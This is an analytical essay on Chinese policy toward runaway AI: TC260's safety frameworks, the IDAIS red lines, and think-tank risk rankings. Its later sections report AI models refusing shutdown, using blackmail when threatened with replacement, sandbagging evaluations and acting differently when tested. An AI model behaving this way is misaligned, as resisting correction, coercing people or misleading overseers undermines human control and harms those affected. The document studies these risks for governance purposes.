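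This may be because the drafters consider loss of control a minor part of the text, or because state media prefer risks that officials can claim to be managing. Some experts close to the government also consider the problem minor. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank could already measure the danger of models being used in cyberattacks, and its tests found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against this.

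A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a similar account of the government as a whole. The speaker cited version 2.0 as evidence that the subject had risen much higher on the agenda, but said officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". Version 3.0 suggests that the regulator's concern has grown since then. Days before version 3.0 was released, Concordia AI reported that the CAC was flagging the risk of loss of control and risks from AI in biology.

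### Whose survival

After version 2.0 came out, the CAC's website published a commentary by Wang Yingchun, who works on AI governance at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wang tied the new principle on loss of control to national security, social stability and human survival. No other text about the framework comes as close to arguing that runaway AI threatens the Chinese state. Chinese doctrine bases national security on party rule, and officials commonly use "social stability" to mean the absence of unrest. But listing the three together does not explain how AI could endanger the party, and an expert's commentary has less authority than the framework itself, even on the regulator's website.

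In a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0. He wrote that it had brought "existential risks", by which he meant risks to humanity, into policy. His examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour.

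Version 3.0 lists national security and human survival as separate concerns. Its first principle calls for prompt action against risks to the lawful rights of the public, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development, without ranking or connecting the four. The fifth principle, on loss of control, refers only to human control and does not mention the state or the party. In the incidents TC260 describes, the people who lose control are users whose shutdown order fails, testers whom a model deceives, and owners of systems that the model breaks into.

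Sheehan and Singer write of the party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Their inference is reasonable, since an AI outside all human control would also be outside the party's, but TC260 does not state it. This omission is not strong evidence that the drafters reject the idea, because a technical document with an official English translation would be an odd place to discuss how the party might fall.

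The framework is more direct about threats from abroad. Its section on computing power accuses certain countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. This is a complaint about American policy, though it doesn't name the United States, and it gives officials a reason to speed up domestic development. The framework also describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" in the same paragraph that calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

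### Guidance, standards and the missing law

The framework has been voluntary for companies since its first version, which AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes as applying mainly to the private sector. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that version 3.0 was not mandatory, but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies against. Companies in China depend on the goodwill of regulators, so this gives the framework more force than the word "voluntary" implies.

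The framework's advice can also become technical standards. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to an American standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, and expect China to turn its version into binding rules much faster. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Concordia AI reported that the plans of that period included frontier risks. By October, standards from the plan for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect, but the CAC already regulated labelling, which is unrelated to loss of control.

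A planned standard on grading risks could give regulators a way to write loss of control into rules. Version 2.0 of the framework proposed grading AI by its level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it, and ten days later TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard. If intelligence counts separately, regulators could treat a very capable model as dangerous even when its users only want help with office work. But the framework leaves it to each industry's regulators to adapt the grades, and a banking or health regulator will probably think first about banks or hospitals.

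On 22 September 2025, TC260 released practice guidelines for AI emergencies, which set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. According to Concordia AI, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks, so they are better suited to an ordinary failure or attack than to a runaway system. A year later, in version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 named emergency response as one of the defences against loss of control.

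In January 2026 the committee also circulated a draft general guide to the security of AI applications, which concerns the everyday use of AI. Its drafters came from two of the largest state banks, government bodies for broadcasting, transport, health and education, and companies including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. These organizations mostly use or sell AI, and are probably most concerned about systems that fail, leak data or get hacked.

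Guidelines on AI agents followed in May 2026, and four months later TC260 gave agents their own category in version 3.0. Wen attributed the change to models moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which meant their online actions could now affect the physical world. The risks in the new category are mostly ordinary: stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misunderstood instructions, tampered tools and corrupted memories. Many require an attacker or a careless administrator. An agent can also drift from its instructions because of flaws in its planning, which is closer to loss of control, but the framework lists deception and resistance to shutdown in its entry on models.

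China has no general AI law that could make the framework's recommendations binding. Concordia AI describes the government's strategy as adding AI provisions to existing laws, and the Cybersecurity Law, amended in October 2025, is an example. Concordia AI judges that the amendment mainly signals policy and creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. Geopolitechs likewise observes that after issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding rules and has used the yearly framework to keep its influence. In mid-October 2026, a month after version 3.0 of the framework, Concordia AI was still reporting on draft AI laws written by experts, which do not bind legislators.

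## Chinese scientists in the international dialogues on red lines

Chinese and foreign scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing called for a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or seek power. Six months later, TC260 issued its first framework, and both behaviours then appeared in the regulator's list of risks. The dialogues began in 2023 and have led to five joint statements. Several of the Chinese signatories advise the government and one is a former vice foreign minister, so they are well placed to explain what runaway AI would mean for China, but they have mostly written about what it would mean for humanity.

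### From Ditchley to London

Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to Tsinghua AIR, the research institute Zhang founded, more than 20 experts met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, on 18–20 October 2023, and some of them signed a statement. The statement came out at the end of October, just before the British summit at which China signed the Bletchley Declaration.

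The Ditchley statement (IDAIS, 2023) warns of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". It asks governments to make developers register powerful models, including open-source copies. It also asks governments to define red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The signatories first defined the lines at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024.

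At the third meeting, in Venice that September, they discussed how to tell when a model is close to a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, or levels of ability at which a model might be about to cross one. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories wanted this because they thought tests give only a rough picture of what a model can do.

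The Venice signatories also called for joint emergency plans and for research into verification, so that states could eventually check one another's claims about AI safety. A government that sees loss of control over AI as a threat to its own security may still race for fear of falling behind. It would have less reason to do so if it could verify that its rivals were slowing down too.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that month's World AI Conference (WAIC) notes that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. They also wanted red lines that outsiders could verify,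 and research into systems that are safe by design.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mainly about misuse. Its statement concerns terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the full text. The signatories expected people with very limited resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They mentioned loss of control only in the closing paragraph, as one of the later risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

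The scientists had good reason to put misuse, the nearer danger, first. It may also have been an attractive subject for a joint appeal because Beijing and Washington can easily agree to oppose terrorists. Even so, the London statement shows less Chinese concern about runaway AI than the Shanghai statement does.

### The five red lines

The list agreed in Beijing, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has five entries, and the signatories planned to add more:

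1. Autonomous replication or improvement. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban extends to a system that builds a different one of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. Help with weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
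4. Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The first two red lines deal with loss of control and the third with misuse. The fourth could involve either, since an AI system may carry out an attack by itself on a criminal's instructions. Enforcing the other four depends on the fifth, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do. Some of the models in TC260's 2026 list of incidents did something close to this by deliberately performing worse under evaluation, but the fifth line refers to systems that deceive "consistently", which a few reported cases do not establish.

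Several of the terms are too vague for an inspector to apply. An agent that manages a company's accounts has some power by design, and the signatories did not specify how much more would be undue. They acknowledged that researchers would have to turn the red lines into practical tests before there was a real chance of a model crossing them.

Chinese researchers have since done some of that work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and warning signs for self-replication, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI and several other dangers. A technical report then checked 18 leading models against them. This work is the closest the red lines have come to a practical result in China, though developers are free to ignore the framework. Concordia AI took part in the Shanghai dialogue, so its account of the dialogue is an insider's.

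The Beijing signatories also proposed ways to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. They also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A government that adopted all these proposals would severely restrict its own companies, as the self-threat argument recommends.

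### Who signed

Yao is the most prominent of the Chinese signatories and has signed all five statements. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and runs an undergraduate programme that has trained the founders of some leading AI start-ups. Xi once sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, though not his warnings about AI. In July 2025 Yao told a reporter that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, comes with no theoretical guarantees (Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). This concern is natural for a theorist, who is used to proving what an algorithm will do.

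Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads CISS, the Tsinghua centre that worked on the glossary with Brookings. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national AI governance committee and runs a safety institute in Beijing. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre.

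The names on the first four statements, as listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, are:

| Signatory | Ditchley, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Xue Lan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
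| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Zhang Ya-Qin took part in the Venice meeting, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists him as a Venice signatory. Yao and Zhang both signed the London Declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

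A signature does not prove that someone attended. The Canadian computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI believes he first visited China more than a year later. A missing name is also weak evidence of disagreement. Zeng did not sign in Shanghai, but he had signed the three previous statements and has continued to warn about AI elsewhere.

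The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed the Beijing red lines, and a co-founder of the start-up Stepfun signed in Shanghai. Two staff members of CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai too. Both have posts in the industry alliance that runs the safety pledge Chinese companies first signed in December 2024. Their signatures linked the dialogues more closely to the bureaucracy but did not commit the ministry to anything.

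### Humanity, states and China

The signatories described what is at stake for humanity in phrases that don't single out the country that builds the AI. In Ditchley they wrote of an "existential risk to humanity", in Beijing of risks to humanity "within our lifetimes", and in Venice of catastrophe "for all of humanity". In the Chinese heading of the Shanghai statement, the purpose of human control is to safeguard human wellbeing.

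One sentence from Ditchley comes closer: "Even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions." The Communist Party is an existing institution, so an official could read this as a warning about party rule. But an "aligned" system does what its designers intend, so the sentence describes such systems taking over the roles of governments or firms. This resembles the slow, passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside in their report.

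Only the London signatories wrote directly about national security. They warned of "unprecedented risks to critical infrastructure and national security" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The threat they described comes from people who misuse AI. The scientists have said separately that AI could disempower institutions, escape control, and threaten national security, but they have not claimed that an escaped system would threaten the Chinese state.

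The format of the dialogues partly explains this. Chinese and Western scientists want a text they can all sign, so they look for interests they all share, which do not include the survival of the Communist Party. The Beijing signatories compared the situation to the Cold War, when scientists and governments cooperated to avoid nuclear catastrophe. The comparison works because a nuclear war would have ruined both sides. A signatory might say something different about China's own position when speaking privately to a Chinese minister.

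Other international appeals with Chinese support are also addressed to the world. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Zeng signed it, and the campaign's website, AI Red Lines, quotes him as writing that "it takes the World to save ourselves and our next generations". He also co-led work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with the stated aim of humanity's common wellbeing and long-term safety. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research from an April 2025 conference in Singapore. It includes research on how to monitor AI systems and intervene in them after release, but a research agenda has little need to specify whose government is at risk.

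### From scientists to leaders

IDAIS has twice presented its proposals to Chinese officials in person. On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side that does not name the officials or record any promises by them. After the Shanghai meeting, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials.

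Hinton's meetings that week are better documented because the hosts published accounts of them. On 24 July 2025 he, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and spoke of pairing innovation with safety governance. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control".

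Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with both men, because his public speeches that week were largely about such risks. The official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed. They show that Chen, a member of the Politburo, listened to Hinton, but not whether Hinton changed his mind.

Hinton proposed in his WAIC speech that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. This would suit a government that accepted that losing control of AI would threaten its own security. It could learn to control its own systems without opening them to foreigners, and it would lose nothing if other countries learned to control theirs.

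Zheng Nanning had the most direct access of all, because he lectured at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025. He directs a state laboratory on combining human and machine intelligence. Three months after the session, at WAIC, he described a coming generation of "intent-driven" AI, which would take a goal from a person and work out how to reach it. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC 2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, report that he expects this generation to bring artificial general intelligence.

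Presenting a slide on safety and governance to a public audience, Zheng, who had lectured the Politburo, said AI was beginning to improve itself. Once it ran its own training, he said, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing AI into use might bring companies or countries a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight, so the winner of a race could lose some control.

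Zheng may not have given the Politburo the same warning in April. He had not spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI before July, and he may have formed or sharpened his view in between, or given the leaders a more conventional lecture. The preface to version 3.0 of TC260's framework contains a very similar warning. Its drafters may have taken the phrase from Zheng, or they and Zheng may both have used language that was common among Chinese experts by then.

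Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council in 2023 and warned that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. China has a permanent seat on the council, so its diplomats could hear this warning from a Chinese scientist. The briefing is a weaker link to China's leadership than Zheng's lecture, and it is better evidence of Zeng's standing abroad than of his influence in Beijing.

The clearest case of a scientist appearing to shape official language predates the dialogues. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative echoed the norms from Xue's committee in calling for human control. Xi's drafters could have found the phrase elsewhere, but a document from a ministry's own expert committee is a likely source. If so, Xue had more effect on official language as chair of a domestic committee than anyone has been shown to have had through IDAIS.

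### China's answer to the safety institutes

The scientists' main achievement within the Chinese system is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. They described it as China's version of the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had founded. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

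They found that concern about catastrophic AI risks had begun among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. The British and American AI safety institutes, announced in November 2023, gave that group an example to follow. Some Chinese experts spoke in favour of a national institute at a BAAI conference in June 2024. After the Third Plenum decision in July, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become that institute, and some set up websites. With a network, the government did not have to choose one of them.

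Fu Ying said CnAISDA had government support, and in July 2025 an official at a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission publicly confirmed this. But Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government.

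Even the name differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a deliberate way to stress safety to foreigners and growth at home.

CnAISDA's launch document is good evidence that the dialogues had some influence. The IDAIS signatories in Beijing wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". In the Chinese text of the launch document, CnAISDA calls for 遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段, which is practically a translation. It also borrows from the Venice statement, whose signatories wanted to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and then set early-warning thresholds. CnAISDA asks for both in a single sentence. These similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence, because Yao, Xue and Fu signed both IDAIS statements and helped to build CnAISDA.

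But CnAISDA's version of these ideas is somewhat weaker, omitting the parts that would have required China to restrain its own companies. The Beijing statement linked those "levers" to compulsory registration, which would let each government monitor the most advanced AI within its borders. CnAISDA left out registration and assigned the monitoring to the international community. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese calls only for early warning (预警), with no threshold that might oblige a developer to stop.

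CnAISDA held its first large public event, a session on development and safety, at WAIC in July 2025. It was the first time the conference had given a main session to safety. CAICT and other members released a revised version of the companies' safety pledge, with 22 signatories, up from 17. The revision added a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but did not define them. CAICT said it would encourage companies to carry out the pledge through disclosure and testing, according to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site.

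### How much the warnings prove

Sceptics can point out that these are the same few people each time. Yao, Xue and Fu work at one university, and most of the leading signatories have long dealt with foreigners. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the group, call its outlook a minority position in Chinese AI policy. They believe the government backed CnAISDA mainly to get a place in international discussions. Other experts close to the government consider the danger remote, including those at the state-affiliated think tank that gave escape from control a medium-to-low priority.

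The statements also bind nobody, and they let Beijing appear responsible at a time when the American government is talking less about AI safety. Fu's article announcing CnAISDA shows how concern for AI safety can be fitted to national interests. She disagreed with Bengio's warnings about releasing powerful open-source models, arguing that the models' transparency makes problems easier to find, although she conceded that they may be easier to misuse. Her argument suits China's developers, who include many of the world's leading open-source developers.

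There is reason to think some signatories are sincere. They were concerned before the summits and the safety institutes existed, and they have said so in China as well as abroad. At WAIC in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Diplomacy did not require such a strong statement, even at a conference with many foreign guests. In London, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a call for governments to delay the release of dangerous models where necessary, especially open-weight ones, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Such a rule would hurt Chinese companies more than most.

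The Chinese scientists' sincerity is easier to establish than their influence. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may have affected Xi's thinking, because his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 included specific measures for monitoring and emergencies. But CnAISDA was only two months old when Xi spoke, and Wagner and Zhou pointed out that the 2021 norms already contained such ideas. Xue deserves some credit under either account. Even after Xi referred to loss of control in July 2026, a contributor to DigiChina thought it was unclear whether China's leaders shared the safety community's worry about AI systems with aims of their own.

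## Scholars and think tanks on putting runaway AI on the national security agenda

Scholars of national security write about dangers to the Chinese state, so they have more reason than the scientists in the dialogues, who wrote for the whole world, to ask what an AI beyond human control would do to China. Several took up the subject between late 2024 and 2026. They disagree about how soon such a system could appear and whether China should worry more about it or about falling behind the United States.

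### Lu Chuanying's case

Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued most directly for putting runaway AI on the national security agenda. On 5 February 2025 he published an essay on AI and national security in *People's Tribune*, a journal managed by the *People's Daily*. According to Concordia AI, he wrote that national security agendas must include existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and irreversible harm to society.

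Lu sorts AI's dangers into defects in the technology, misuse or careless deployment, and society's weak capacity to respond. He discusses cyberattacks that AI carries out automatically, and the danger of using systems nobody can explain for critical decisions, such as those in nuclear command and control. The nuclear example comes close to the argument that a state's own AI can threaten its security, because a state that installed such a system would have put the danger inside its own chain of command. But the officials who installed it could presumably remove it, so it is not loss of control in the strict sense.

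Lu is more a go-between than an official. He used to work at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, which the local government backs, and has taken part in unofficial talks with American think tanks on cybersecurity and AI. The publication of his essay in a party journal shows that the editors found the argument acceptable, but not that the leadership agreed with it.

Lu also proposed an institution to coordinate safety work among government, industry and researchers, with the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model. Within days, Chinese institutions announced CnAISDA in Paris. They must have planned it before the essay came out, so Lu was probably supporting an existing campaign. Later that year, Washington turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

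In a talk to the technology company Alibaba on 3 April, which Concordia AI also reported, Lu ranked existential risk from AI as more serious than its dangers to national and military security. This differs slightly from his position in the essay. A government can put a danger to all humanity on its security agenda, as many have done with pandemics, without believing that its own country would suffer first. Lu used the danger as a reason for China and the United States to work together. The argument that runaway AI threatens China itself would give China a reason to act even if the United States refused.

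His later work develops the case for cooperation. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, an October 2025 article on AI competition under the second Trump administration, Lu and Cai (2025) described American policy as shedding its ethical concerns and relying more on sanctions. They still saw considerable room for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. They proposed that the two countries manage their competition in basic research, collaborate on risk research, and focus on crisis control in security matters.

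In 2026 Lu turned to other parts of the problem. He wrote the opening essay of CISS's *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a March collection on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal groups and other non-state actors. The collection grew out of talks with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich in February, and the scientists who met in London in April chose much the same subject. Lu then compared American and Chinese paths to AGI in CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), published in June after the two presidents had agreed to open government talks on AI. In the same volume Xiao Qian, another member of the centre's AI project, wrote that the two countries should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation.

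One other writer, the legal scholar Zhang Xin, explicitly linked loss of control to national security in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a commentary published on the website of the state-run *Global Times* shortly after the Politburo's April 2025 study session. Zhang listed algorithmic bias, data abuse, deepfakes, job losses, ethical failures "and even" technology out of control (技术失控), and wrote that such risks might disturb the economic and social order and could even threaten national security. Zhang applied this warning to the whole list rather than to loss of control specifically. Zhang then accused certain Western countries of adding to the danger by blocking China's access to technology.

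### Falling behind as a security risk

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities. In December 2024, two months before Lu's essay, the head of the office of its research centre on Xi's holistic approach to national security treated the subject differently in an essay for the journal *Contemporary China and World*. The party's publicity department had approved the centre's creation, so this essay came from closer to the state than Lu's did.

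According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay treats AI as the newest and most prominent field of national security. The risks it lists include attacks that trick AI systems, decisions nobody can explain, deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks, social upheaval, and developing AI more slowly than other countries.

In the essay, CICIR's expert rejects developing AI first and governing it later, and calls for early regulation alongside technical progress. The expert recommends keeping AI out of the hands of people who would make weapons of mass destruction, and researching ways to make models easier to interpret. The expert also accepts that a scientific innovation could set off a catastrophe. But Concordia AI found that the essay contains no explicit scenario of people losing control of an AI system, only the standard phrase that AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

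CICIR's list counts slow AI development as a security risk, which considerably weakens the argument that losing control of AI threatens China's own security. An official who follows the list can reply that restraint also carries a security risk, which must be weighed against a danger the essay does not describe.

Security experts were aware of the danger despite the omission. After TC260 issued its first framework, specialists commented on it in *China Information Security*, a journal overseen by a government centre that evaluates information security. A researcher from that centre highlighted the provisions on preventing loss of human control. Experts at Zhongguancun Lab, a national laboratory, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and cited warnings by Hinton and by the scientists who had met in Venice.

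The worry about falling behind is even plainer in Lan and Kang (2025), *人工智能诱发国家政治安全风险的运作机理、样态表征及规制路径*, published in a journal on party and government affairs. The article examines how AI creates risks to political security and how the state should control them. Its starting point, the safety of the political system, is consistent with the self-threat argument. Lan and Kang recommend careful use of the technology, Marxist principles and new institutions, but they also call it imperative for China to win a leading position in AI.

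### Li Yan and the two dangers

A second CICIR expert, Li Yan, who directs the think tank's institute for technology and cybersecurity, has since described the danger that the December essay left out. In 2024, she had separated the task of understanding why AI matters to national security from the task of building the capacity to protect the country, in *人工智能与国家安全* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security"). She complained that researchers had produced few practical frameworks for the second task.

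In a late 2025 interview about technological competition with the United States, she named two global risks. According to Concordia AI, one was losing control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves. She noted that the UN secretary-general had compared this danger to pandemics. The other was strategic misjudgment between great powers. She thought uncertainty about technology could make such misjudgments worse, and that without good crisis management they could lead to a confrontation nobody could stop.

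The two dangers call for different responses. Engineers can work on controlling a machine without knowing American intentions, but to prevent a misjudgment, Beijing has to know what Washington is building and why, and has to persuade Washington that Beijing's account of its own work is honest. The dangers also make each other worse, since governments that misread a rival's progress may deploy their own systems before testing them properly. Li's pairing therefore gives Beijing a reason to talk to Washington, though a reader who distrusts the Americans could take it as a reason to keep up with them.

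Li accuses the United States of having planned for "cognitive warfare" since 2015 and of now strengthening it with ideologically slanted AI models. She says Washington is treating China as it once treated the Soviet Union and Japan, while deregulating at home and sharing technology with a small group of allies. She presents China's response as self-reliance, openness and supervision of risks.

Li's warning is evidence that at least some of China's security experts are paying attention to loss of control. It does not show that views at CICIR changed during 2025, because the essay and the interview came from different experts, and experts at the same think tank often hold different opinions. Li speaks of uncertainty for "the world", much as the scientists do, and does not single out the Chinese state as the likely victim.

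### A ranking by likelihood

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page report published on 24 November 2025. Concordia AI attributes the report to CAICT, as does *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The institute helps write national AI standards and tests models, so its priorities may affect what companies have to do.

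CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, how likely it is to occur, and how mature the technology is:

| Priority | What CAICT puts there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already present in current systems; no examples given | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Fairly low severity, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
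| Low | Uses still at the experimental stage; risks of limited reach | Little harm so far |

CAICT ranks a chatbot that leaks data above an AGI that nobody can control. This suggests that it gives a lot of weight to near-term likelihood and technical maturity. If it had simply multiplied the size of each harm by its probability, a very large disaster could have ranked near the top even if it was unlikely.

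CAICT's method is a reasonable way to decide what inspectors should do next year. CAICT had just tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, a problem a regulator can act on at once. The method suits loss of control less well, because defences against it may take years to develop and will be of little use if work starts only when the danger is close. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

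Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University wrote in *人工智能生存性风险* (2024) that existential risk depends on the arrival of AGI or superintelligence, which still faced obstacles. They attributed most of the present trouble to AI systems whose goals deviate from what people want, and wrote that this deviation had already caused social problems involving algorithms and jobs.

CAICT's next report casts some doubt on its ranking. CAICT (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, a guide for industry published in January, says that global attention has shifted from broad risks to the practical ones that hold back the use of AI. It advises the finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecommunications sectors. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the guide's four authors have ties to CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs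 the police.

Yet these authors cite evidence that current models resist control. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs when it faced being switched off. They also cite research on models that behave more safely when they detect a test, and they list "technology out of control" among the systemic problems that fixed defences cannot handle.

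None of these experiments involved AGI, but they show that some of the behaviour behind CAICT's "medium to low" category was already appearing in commercial models. The authors also admit that companies find it hard to calculate the probability of events such as AI being used in chemical or biological weapons. If so, a ranking that depends on likelihood is least reliable for the most severe risks, because there is no record of past cases to count.

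CAICT's testing had meanwhile become narrower. ChinAI found that the first version of CAICT's safety benchmark, in April 2024, had covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. The change is consistent with the low priority CAICT gives to the distant danger of runaway AI, though it could have other causes, such as cost.

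### Planning for the worst case

*从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), an article in the journal *China Soft Science*, examines how China could avoid an AI "Chernobyl". Weng Chunlu is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He defines the worst case as an AI that breaks out of human control and brings down society's values, technology and order together. He argues that planners should treat this as a certain threat rather than an unlikely event.

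Weng therefore proposes that important AI systems have physical cut-off devices independent of their software, and that any model able to write code by itself undergo a "cognitive audit" every month. Developers would bear lifelong responsibility for extreme harm. If any region detected such a danger, authorities could freeze the relevant functions of similar systems worldwide until they had checked them. He also suggests that a group of people live without any contact with AI, so that it could never learn how they think. He borrows this idea from the Chinese science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and concedes that it sounds like fiction.

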